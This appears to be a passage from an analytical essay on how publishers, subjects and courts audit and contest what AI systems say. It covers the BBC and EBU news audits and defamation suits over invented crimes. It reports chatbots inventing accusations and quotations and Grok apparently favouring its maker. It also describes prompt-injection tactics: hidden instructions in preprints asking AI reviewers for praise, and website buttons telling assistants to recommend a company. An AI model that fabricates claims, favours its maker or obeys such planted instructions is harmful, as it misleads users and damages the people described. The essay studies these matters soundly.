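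The subject of an obscure entry may also be the only person watching it. Hadad and colleagues found that users' suggestions in Grokipedia's first weeks were concentrated on pages such as those about Musk, his companies, Adolf Hitler and climate change. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people had made 42.6% of all human suggestions. A firm like Corrie can't count on a knowledgeable stranger to report flattering errors in its entry.

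Grok also decides on edits to entries about its own maker, a conflict of interest that Wikipedia's guideline would rule out for a human reviewer. On January 31, 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him, although files released the day before mentioned him several times. One suggestion doesn't establish a pattern, and Grok makes false suggestions about other people too. But in Finke and Casper's tests, xAI's models favored their maker more than any other company's models favored theirs, which is reason enough to test Grok's decisions directly. Researchers could give Grok matched corrections about Musk and about the head of a rival company, half of them true, and compare how often it accepts each kind.

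Mistakes in these decisions can spread to chatbots' answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. A subject who gets an encyclopedia entry changed, whether to correct it or to slant it, may therefore also change some of what chatbots tell people.

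## News publishers auditing how AI assistants use their reporting

In two large audits published in 2025, public broadcasters evaluated how AI assistants answer questions about the news. They chose the questions, graded answers that often drew on their own reporting, and published the results, although they compete with the assistants for audiences. Wikipedia, by contrast, tries to keep people with a stake away from the final decision. Newer models have since replaced the ones the broadcasters tested, so the error rates are out of date, but the audits are still useful for judging how well publishers do as evaluators.

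### The BBC's first audit

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics then graded 362 answers. They found significant issues in 51% of the answers and some issue in about nine out of ten (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*). The BBC normally blocks AI companies from its website, but it told Owen (2025) that it had let the assistants in for the test.

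Anyone could have caught some of the errors. Gemini claimed that Britain's National Health Service advises smokers to quit by methods other than vaping, when the service recommends vaping as a way to quit. Other errors concerned the BBC's own articles. Eight quotations that assistants attributed to the BBC were altered or missing from the cited page. The BBC's widely repeated 13% error rate for quotations is those eight cases divided by the 62 answers that quoted its articles.

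### Twenty-two broadcasters and 2,709 answers

The BBC then joined the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, for a larger audit with 22 broadcasters from 18 countries. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The organisers took 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" They chose topics that most of the broadcasters had covered and did not look for difficult ones.
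2. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put these questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, with a request to use its own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted their blocks.
3. Each broadcaster's journalists, 271 in total, graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.
4. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and "editorialization", meaning added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. An issue was significant if it materially affected the answer, for instance by misleading readers about the facts.
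5. Project staff at each broadcaster rechecked every significant issue, and the central team then made another check.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The accuracy row below excludes misquotations; including them raises the overall figure from 17% to 20%.

| Answers with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
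| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

The 45% includes answers with serious sourcing problems, so it is not the share of answers that were factually wrong. Gemini had by far the worst overall rate but the fewest significant factual errors. It accounted for 483 of the 848 answers with serious sourcing problems, and without it the 45% would have been about 34%. Some of these sourcing problems hardly depend on the grader, because 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page, which a computer can check.

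The wording of the prompts may have caused other sourcing problems. In 54% of Gemini's answers, journalists noticed wrong or unverifiable claims about sources, such as "according to" a broadcaster with no link to that broadcaster's work. EBU suggests that Gemini may have been responding to the request to use the broadcaster's reporting. Most people don't add such a request to their questions. The request gave broadcasters more of their own material to check. Asking every question a second time without it would have shown how many errors, if any, it caused.

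### Where privileged knowledge helped

When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a Radio France comedy segment. It repeated a lewd joke about Musk's arm as news and added words to a quotation from the show. Its link for the segment led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this. A Radio France journalist would probably recognise the programme, whereas an outside evaluator would have had to find the segment and realise that it was satire.

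Broadcasters can also check claims about what they have and have not published. Perplexity responded that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had articles on it. Norway's NRK found that assistants had invented links to its website, and worried that readers would think it had removed stories without explanation. NRK can check its archive to see whether a page ever existed, which is much harder for a reader who reaches a dead link.

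Altered quotations are the clearest case, because the publisher can spot the change and anyone with the article can confirm it. Perplexity quoted a union leader in Birmingham as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article she spoke of "savage pay cuts". It also supplied two quotations about the same strike that the BBC couldn't find anywhere. Across the whole audit, journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 128 of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations. In 87 of those 128, the assistant had cited the broadcaster's own reporting.

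The BBC also complained about an error that flattered it. Gemini described a consensus among "the BBC News and other health authorities" about bird flu, and the BBC objected that it reports on experts' views and isn't a health authority. Corrie might not have objected to a similar compliment. One example can't show that broadcasters generally report flattering errors, but impartiality is part of their reputation, so they have a reason to reject some kinds of praise.

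Most of the answers in the 45% had little to do with the journalists' knowledge of their own reporting. The 45% covers about 1,200 answers, but journalists found significant inaccuracies in the use of their own reporting in only about 330, or 15% of the answers that referred to it. When they judged an answer about American tariffs, they were knowledgeable outsiders who had to look things up, and some answers took them several hours to check.

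### What the broadcasters stood to gain

The same report calls for publishers to have more control over whether and how assistants use their content, and for prominent links to the original articles. It also urges regulators to consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' news through assistants. In a press release, EBU (2025) said its members were also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. A high error rate strengthens the case for all these demands. In July 2026, EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies at an event alongside UN talks in Geneva. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in support.

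Broadcasters also stand to lose audience. The report mentions that the Financial Times's search traffic had fallen by 25–30%, and the trade press made the same connection under the headline *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025). An Ofcom survey covered by Ponsford (2026) found that one in five Britons were getting news through AI by September 2026.

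The complaints can be true despite these interests. In research the BBC published alongside the audit, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Broadcasters therefore have good reason to find real errors, and finding many also strengthens their case for regulation.

The publishers' stake probably had more influence on matters of judgement. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT referred to "positive developments" on climate change, because some people might consider the measures inadequate or harmful. Germany's ARD criticised Gemini for attributing to ARD's news programme the view that limiting global warming is "crucial". Both objections make sense for a broadcaster that has to appear neutral, but many readers wouldn't notice anything wrong with either answer.

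Canada's CBC thought assistants should cite news organisations directly instead of Wikipedia articles based on their reporting. This is reasonable advice that would also bring CBC more readers. The grading rules sensibly did not penalise assistants for using other sources. But CBC/Radio-Canada was also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement while its journalists graded ChatGPT. Radio-Canada complained that 58% of the 108 sources ChatGPT gave it were Wikipedia pages. EBU acknowledges that the lawsuit may explain why, in which case Radio-Canada's own legal action helped cause the problem it was criticising.

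### How much the safeguards could do

Hiding the assistants' names makes it harder for a journalist to favour one company over another. It doesn't correct for a general dislike of AI assistants, since the journalists knew all the answers came from AI. Some could probably also guess which assistant wrote an answer. ARD's staff noticed that Gemini kept changing how it presented sources, and Perplexity sometimes attached long lists of links, including 19 to one answer.

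The organisers could have tested for a general dislike by mixing in answers written by journalists at other broadcasters. These answers would also have provided a baseline, since human reporting contains errors too. People named in newspaper stories report mistakes in about half of them. Significant issues in 45% of the AI answers would look much worse if the rate for human answers were 5% than if it were 30%.

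Rechecking the answers flagged for significant issues can remove false alarms but can't recover missed faults. Suppose 40 of 100 answers have a serious fault. Journalists catch 32 of these and wrongly flag 13 sound answers, so they report a rate of 45%. If the recheck removes 10 of the 13 false alarms, the reported rate drops to 35%, which is below the true 40% because the 8 missed faults are still not counted. A recheck can therefore make an interested party's audit understate the fault rate.

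Rechecking the flags could also have had almost no effect, because the people who did it worked for the same broadcasters as the people who made the flags and probably shared their idea of what is serious. The EBU doesn't report how many flags were removed or how often two journalists agreed about the same answer, so it is unclear whether 45% is too high or too low.

No outsider ruled on disputed flags, and the procedure gave AI companies no chance to contest them. The companies would also have been interested parties, like the newspaper reporters who disputed most complaints about their own stories, but they might have pointed to a source that a journalist had overlooked. No company appears to have published a detailed reply, which would be difficult because the report prints totals and examples, not all the graded answers.

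An independent fact-checker could have done much of the missing work by checking random samples of the answers. Checking 200 flagged answers would have shown what share deserved the flag, to within about seven percentage points. Checking 200 unflagged answers would have shown how much the journalists had missed.

### Were some broadcasters stricter?

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. The EBU warns that the audit wasn't designed to compare broadcasters, and that each rated only about 120 answers. The audit produced 23 sets of ratings because Finland's Yle worked in two languages.

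Even if every broadcaster had faced the same error rate and applied the same standard, small samples would produce some gap between the highest and lowest rates among the 23 sets. The last column gives a rough estimate of that gap, based on the overall rates and the average number of answers per set.

| Type of significant issue | Lowest | Highest | Gap | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
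| Any | 26% | 67% | 41 points | 18 points |
| Sourcing | 14% | 51% | 37 points | 16 points |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 8% | 40% | 32 points | 14 points |
| Direct quotations | 2% | 25% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Context | 4% | 24% | 20 points | 12 points |
| Opinion presented as fact | 1% | 17% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Editorialization | 2% | 15% | 13 points | 10 points |

The gaps for sourcing and accuracy are more than twice what chance would produce, but chance could explain most of the gap for direct quotations. We would expect this if strictness varied, because comparing a quotation with an article leaves little room for different standards. Judging editorialization leaves plenty of room for them, yet its gap isn't much larger than chance would produce either. The samples for quotations and editorialization are small enough that we could miss real differences.

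The assistants may also have performed worse in some languages. For example, they were more likely to include links when they answered in English. The EBU says differences in how broadcasters applied the scale probably contributed too, but it can't say by how much. Broadcasters had been given written guidance, videos and examples.

Two broadcasters that use the same language could test whether a difference in their grades comes from the graders or the answers by exchanging the answers they collected. The German broadcasters ARD and ZDF both asked the questions in German. If ARD's journalists graded the same answers more harshly than ZDF's journalists did, the difference would come from the graders. If both groups graded the answers collected by ARD more harshly than those collected by ZDF, it would come from the answers.

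### The BBC's improvement

The BBC took part in both audits, and its rate of significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. These rates come from 362 and 237 answers respectively, so the margin of error on the 14-point fall is about 8 points either way. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but it could explain the smaller fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%. The largest change was in Gemini's problems with context, which fell from 36% to 5%.

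The second audit used different questions. With so many broadcasters to coordinate, the organisers had to choose the questions further in advance, so they included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. That probably made the second audit easier. But the BBC had used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first audit and used free versions of all four in the second, which may have made it harder.

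The BBC's stake makes the improvement more believable, because a lower error rate weakens its case against the assistants. For the same reason, a newspaper reporter's admission of a mistake was better evidence than a denial. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis but does not appear to have published another round by early December 2026.

### Audits by people outside the broadcasters

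After its first audit, the BBC called for a regulator or research institute to evaluate assistants regularly. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran such an evaluation in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, but only for two weeks in February 2026. Most of the researchers are at Stanford University and don't compete with AI assistants for readers. Two of the eight have ties to the AI company Together AI, so they may have other interests.

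| | Broadcasters, 2025 | Suzgun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 general ones, plus some local ones | 2,100 about details in that day's BBC stories |
| Form of answer | Free text | One of five options |
| Failure | A significant issue of any kind | The wrong option |
| Graders | 271 journalists | A program that compared each choice with an answer key |
| Failure rate | 45% of answers | 12% of answers |

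The difference between 45% and 12% does not measure the broadcasters' bias, because Suzgun and his colleagues tested newer models and did not count missing links, misleading context or stray opinions against the answers. They also gave the chatbots options to choose from, which made the questions easier. On one day in April, they repeated the test with and without options, and average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

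Longer answers also have more places to go wrong. If an assistant gets each fact right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with ten facts contains at least one error is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

An assistant could therefore score 95% on single facts and still make an error in 40% of its longer answers, although some of those errors would be too minor for the broadcasters to count.

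The university test still relied on the BBC's articles for its answer key. One BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language industry sources gave 10–12%. A chatbot that answered 10% was marked wrong, although it had accurately repeated another source. In about a third of all errors, the chatbot had similarly found a related source with different details. The test measures agreement with the BBC's reporting, which is usually but not always correct. It doesn't rely on the opinions of anyone there, so the BBC's current dispute with AI companies can't influence the grades.

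A publisher can influence chatbots' access to its articles. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) notes that its test disadvantages companies that respect the BBC's restrictions. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, though Claude still chose the right option 90% of the time. In the broadcasters' audits, by contrast, the blocks were lifted, so assistants had access they normally lack.

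The university test also offers some evidence on whether the broadcasters differed in strictness. It used a fixed answer key, and average accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within about 2.4 points of English. Only Hindi was far behind, at 79%. If language made so little difference in 2025 too, it can hardly explain why one broadcaster found accuracy problems five times as often as another. But the researchers didn't test smaller languages such as Georgian and Lithuanian, which older models may have handled less well.

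Other auditors have found some of the same types of error as the broadcasters. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and had its staff score the answers. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes many reliable answers, but some contained outdated information and some presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. BBC journalists had noticed the same mistake in 2024, when two assistants described changes to an energy price cap as UK-wide although they didn't apply in Northern Ireland. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported that eight AI search engines were all bad at citing news.

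Audits not run by publishers can still contradict one another. *Introducing NewsBench*, from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reports at least one factual error in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 43% of Grok's. In a test by Suzgun and his colleagues, Grok 4 was right 95% of the time and GPT-5 85%. Differences in model versions and questions may explain the reversal, but an auditor's choice of method clearly matters a lot even when the auditor isn't a broadcaster.

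Audits can also find opposite trends. While the error rate the BBC measured was falling, NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation, builds its questions around known falsehoods. The chatbots it tested had also stopped declining to answer, with refusals down from 31% to zero, and a chatbot that refuses can't repeat a false claim. The broadcasters excluded refusals from their error rates.

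The American broadcaster NPR, one of the 22 in the 2025 audit, later worked with NewsGuard on a test whose results were more favorable to chatbots. They put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Search engines also compete for NPR's audience, so the comparison isn't clearly against NPR's interests. But a broadcaster that only wanted to discredit chatbots would have had little reason to publish it.

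## Complaints and lawsuits over what AI systems say about people and companies

When the broadcasters graded AI assistants, the developers had no chance to contest the grades. In a lawsuit or a complaint to a regulator, the developer can respond, and an official with no stake in the outcome decides. But the official decides whether the developer broke the law, and publishing a false statement is not always illegal.

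### A murder conviction that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Decoder notes that it is unclear where those details came from.

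Holmen could tell at once which parts were true. An outsider could also have ruled out the murders, because such a case would have left court files and national news coverage. The correct family details were harder for a stranger to check, and they made the story more convincing to anyone who knew him. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes Holmen's worry that some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

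In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority and asked it to fine OpenAI. The complaint relies on the principle that personal data must be accurate, according to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*. OpenAI responded that it was reviewing the case. ChatGPT has stopped giving the answer, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's new internet access (heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*). If noyb is right, the underlying model may still produce the story when it doesn't search. As of early December 2026, the authority does not appear to have published a decision.

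### Correcting a record and correcting a model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding their own statement. A company normally has a month to respond. While it checks disputed data, the person can ask it to restrict its use of that data.

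The right belongs only to the person the data describe. Holmen's neighbour couldn't use it to remove a flattering error about Holmen. Companies don't have this right, so Corrie couldn't invoke it over its founding year.

In 2024, noyb had already complained about a much smaller error, a wrong date of birth. Heise online reports that OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts.

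A clinic can correct a patient's date of birth by overwriting it in their record, but a language model has no such entry. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which the model uses to predict which words are likely to come next. The same weights help to produce answers about other people and subjects, so changing them to fix one date can make other answers wrong that were right before.

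It is also hard to confirm that a fix has worked. Suppose a false claim appears in one of every 1,000 answers, and a tester asks 1,000 times after the fix without seeing it. A model that nobody had fixed would pass that test 37% of the time, because

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The tester needs about 3,000 clean answers to bring this down to 5%. Even then, the result covers only the wording the tester used, and the next version of the model will need a new test.

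When an assistant searches the web before answering, an error may come from a web page, and correcting the page may be enough. This won't work if the assistant misread a correct page or if the page never existed.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT instead described a nonexistent case in which the group's founder accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money while serving as its treasurer and chief financial officer. It also made up the text of the legal complaint.

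Walters swore that he had never held either post and that nobody had accused him of these things, according to the *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He knew his own career best, but others could check most of his account without him. The foundation could confirm who its treasurers were, and a court could confirm that it had no such case. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within 90 minutes that the story was false.

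A Georgia court nevertheless ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Eric Goldman's blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes its reasons at length:

- **Meaning.** Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings and knew from experience that it could invent things. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact, and he did not believe it.
- **Fault.** Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He was also a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
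- **Damage.** Walters conceded that he had lost nothing. He also hadn't asked for a retraction, which ruled out punitive damages.

Walters's lawyers argued that a company that constantly warns users that its answers may be false must know it is spreading falsehoods. They compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not". The court replied, in effect, that a company can know it makes mistakes without being careless. The lawyers' reasoning would make a developer more liable for being honest about its errors, but the court's might allow a prominent enough warning to excuse almost anything.

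None of the court's reasons depended on the accusation being true. If verdicts were the reference standard, Walters's complaint would count as a mistaken flag, although he was right about every fact. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that a similar claim would be hard to win in England too, because English law requires serious harm to a reputation and the only reader recognized the error. Walters does not appear to have appealed.

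### Robby Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's claim that he was at the Capitol riot. He knows where he was that day, while court records can show only that he was not charged over the riot.

According to the lawsuit, Meta had responded to Starbuck's earlier complaints by removing his name from the chatbot's written answers, but its voice feature kept making false claims. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and acknowledged that the fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. The two sides settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on the claim. However, Kaplan's apology went against his employer's interest, which makes it good evidence that Starbuck was right.

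Starbuck sued Google that October over 22 answers, which Judge Meghan Adams lists in her ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Six mention criminal charges, a conviction or a criminal record, including a guilty plea after a shooting. Court files could confirm or rule these out. Many of the others mention accusations of sexual misconduct. Starbuck can say he knows of no such accusations, but no records can prove that nobody ever made one.

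Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the answers and had failed to name "a single person who was actually misled", as Brittain (2025) reports in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. Google doesn't argue that the answers were true. Starbuck says two people asked him about false claims they had got from Google's AI, but he hasn't identified them.

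On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case, so it can now move on to the gathering of evidence. At this stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling isn't a finding that Starbuck is right. Adams distinguished the case from Walters's partly because the Georgia court had evidence about the warnings and the reader, while he had none yet. Starbuck also says that he warned Google's lawyers twice before the first of the 22 answers appeared, which could help him prove actual malice.

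Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot itself. He says its responses included admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck wants the court to disbelieve the chatbot about him and believe it about Google. Adams allowed both admissions because they could conceivably be true. Without support, they are very weak evidence of what happened, because a system that can invent a shooting can also invent a user count, and this count is suspiciously exact. Google's logs would be much better evidence, but Google has both privileged knowledge of what happened and a stake in the case.

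Google's complaint about misuse also matters for anyone who asks subjects to test AI systems. Starbuck's 22 answers could have come from 25 ordinary questions or from thousands of leading ones. If his report is correct, the answers show that the system could produce such claims. Estimating how often it did so would require a record of every prompt, including those that got accurate answers.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

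In September 2024, staff at the solar firm Wolf River found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, described a lawsuit against the firm by Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the firm. Across different searches, one answer dated the suit to April 2022, another dated it to March 2024, and a third suggested that the firm was among those whose settlements had returned over $300,000 to consumers.

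Wolf River Electric knew that nobody had served it with a lawsuit, and its legal complaint, *LTL LED, LLC vs. Google LLC* (2025), supports this by going through the four web pages cited for the first answer. The attorney general's announcement named ten other parties, and neither it nor a radio station's report on the case mentioned Wolf River. A reader could have made the same check in a few minutes, so the firm's main contribution was having a reason to do it.

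The complaint is more selective about other criticism. It denies that the announcement or the radio report accused Wolf River of high-pressure sales tactics, an easy denial since neither names the firm. For the newspaper article and customer reviews cited on the same point, it denies only that they mention a lawsuit by the attorney general over such tactics. A sceptical reader like those in Milgrom and Roberts's model might infer that some customers had complained of pressure. That inference could be unfair, since lawyers don't need to contest criticism they aren't suing over. But a developer that accepted the firm's objection should delete the claim about the lawsuit and check the rest of the answer separately.

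Wolf River also has privileged knowledge of the harm. It reports that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 and that a non-profit withdrew projects worth about $174,000. A court can question both customers. The firm's claim that it lost $24.7 million in 2024 is much harder to check, because it depends on how much the firm would have sold otherwise. By June 2025, it estimated the total damage at $110 million to $210 million. The firm could exaggerate its losses even if it is entirely right that the statement was false.

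PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* adds that, according to Wolf River's chief executive, competitors used the invented lawsuit to put customers off the company. In the economic models, a competitor corrects errors that flatter a firm but has no reason to correct errors that hurt the firm. The AI answers also advised dissatisfied customers to complain to the attorney general, and Wolf River says several did. An outsider who later looked for records could find real complaints partly caused by a false answer.

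Google said it had "acted quickly to fix it", but in November 2025 a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced an answer mentioning the lawsuit. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The law blog describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because the firm doesn't seem to be a public figure and has evidence of financial loss. The case appears to have had no verdict by early December.

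### Errors that are partly true

Other plaintiffs object to answers that combined real facts wrongly. Haynes Boone reports that Microsoft's Bing confused the technologist Jeffery Battle with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. That case went to private arbitration. James Keene sued Google over AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence, in one case "according to Wikipedia". Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. He once went undercover in prison to get a confession from a suspected serial killer who was serving life, so the system probably attributed that man's sentence to Keene. In September 2026 a judge let part of the case proceed, and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene now alleges the errors continued until late that month.

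Sergii Grybniak's complaint is closer to a dispute over wording. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations for trial, and he settled without admitting anything. He sued Google and xAI over answers that said a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deception. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), an answer from Grok was right about the SEC's view but apparently wrong about the court's. Grybniak's objection is sound, but he would presumably prefer that the answer also omit the SEC's accusation. An accurate summary would include the accusation and say that no court had upheld it.

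Courts in different countries can also treat similar errors differently. In Munich, two publishers sued Google after AI Overviews linked them to fraudulent schemes. Google had not corrected the claims after a formal letter, according to ASIS International (2026). The court held that AI Overviews are Google's own words, not protected search results, so Google is liable for them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*).

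### Blocking a name

A developer that can't reliably remove a false claim about a person can stop its chatbot from discussing them. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Another was "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

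A block prevents new false answers about the subject, but also true ones. If the assistant in the earlier example refused to discuss Corrie, it would stop making 100 false statements about the firm and also 900 true ones. A customer could no longer learn about the 2024 recall from it. A dishonest firm might welcome that, so developers have to check requests for blocks as carefully as other flags.

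Blocking a name also affects people who never complained. The block on "David Mayer" applied to everyone with that name, and it stopped ChatGPT from finishing ordinary tasks, such as summarising a letter, if the name came up. Someone could also deliberately keep ChatGPT from summarising a web page by putting a blocked name in it.

A narrower filter could block only answers that link Holmen's name to murder. It would leave his other details available, but a differently worded accusation might get through, and the filter would also stop ChatGPT from explaining that the murder story was false. Warnings affect other users least because they remove nothing, but they do little for the person or company described if readers ignore them. In a January 2026 brief to a federal judge in Illinois, Google argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according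 to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Wolf River lost customers, however, which suggests that some users do take them as fact.

### Publishing material for chatbots to find

Subjects can publish pages for chatbots to find without waiting for a developer to act. Wolf River could post a statement that the attorney general has never sued it, with a link to the list of companies that the attorney general did sue, so that anyone could check the correction. But the same method works for false claims. The BBC journalist's made-up blog post ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, and chatbots repeated the claim within a day.

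He chose a topic that almost no one else had written about. A false claim about a famous company would have to compete with thousands of other pages, whereas most of what is online about a small firm like Corrie may come from the firm itself. The AI answers that are easiest to influence are therefore probably about firms that few outsiders check.

Some companies try to influence AI assistants directly. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that, when clicked, also instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. They counted attempts, so the figure doesn't show how often assistants followed the instructions.

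Researchers have also tried to influence AI reviews of their own papers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions. The instructions were in white or tiny text, and some asked for "a positive review only". One author defended them as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. That doesn't explain the requests for praise, since a harmless hidden phrase could have exposed the use of AI.

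Starbuck gained influence more openly. As part of the settlement, Meta hired him as an adviser on political bias in its AI. In his complaint about the riot, he had shown that he could recognise false statements about his own life, but that is little evidence that he can judge how a chatbot should describe other people's politics. Meta may have had good reasons to want a conservative critic's advice, but he is an interested party on political bias too.

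### Lawsuits nobody files

In June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy counted only nine American defamation claims over AI output. We can't infer from this count how often AI systems make damaging errors, because the subject of an error can sue only if they see the answer, know it is false, suffer enough harm to sue over, and can afford a lawsuit.

The cases that reach a judgment are an even more selective group. Nina Brown, a media law professor quoted by PPC Land, expects AI companies to settle when they are vulnerable. If she is right, published verdicts will come disproportionately from weak claims like Walters's, and a developer's court record will make its systems seem more accurate than they are.

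Lawsuits reveal kinds of error a tester might not think to look for, such as a sentence moved from one person in a story to another or a regulator's accusation presented as a court's finding. But all the statements in these cases were unflattering. If Google had credited Wolf River with an award it never won, the firm would have had no reason to sue.
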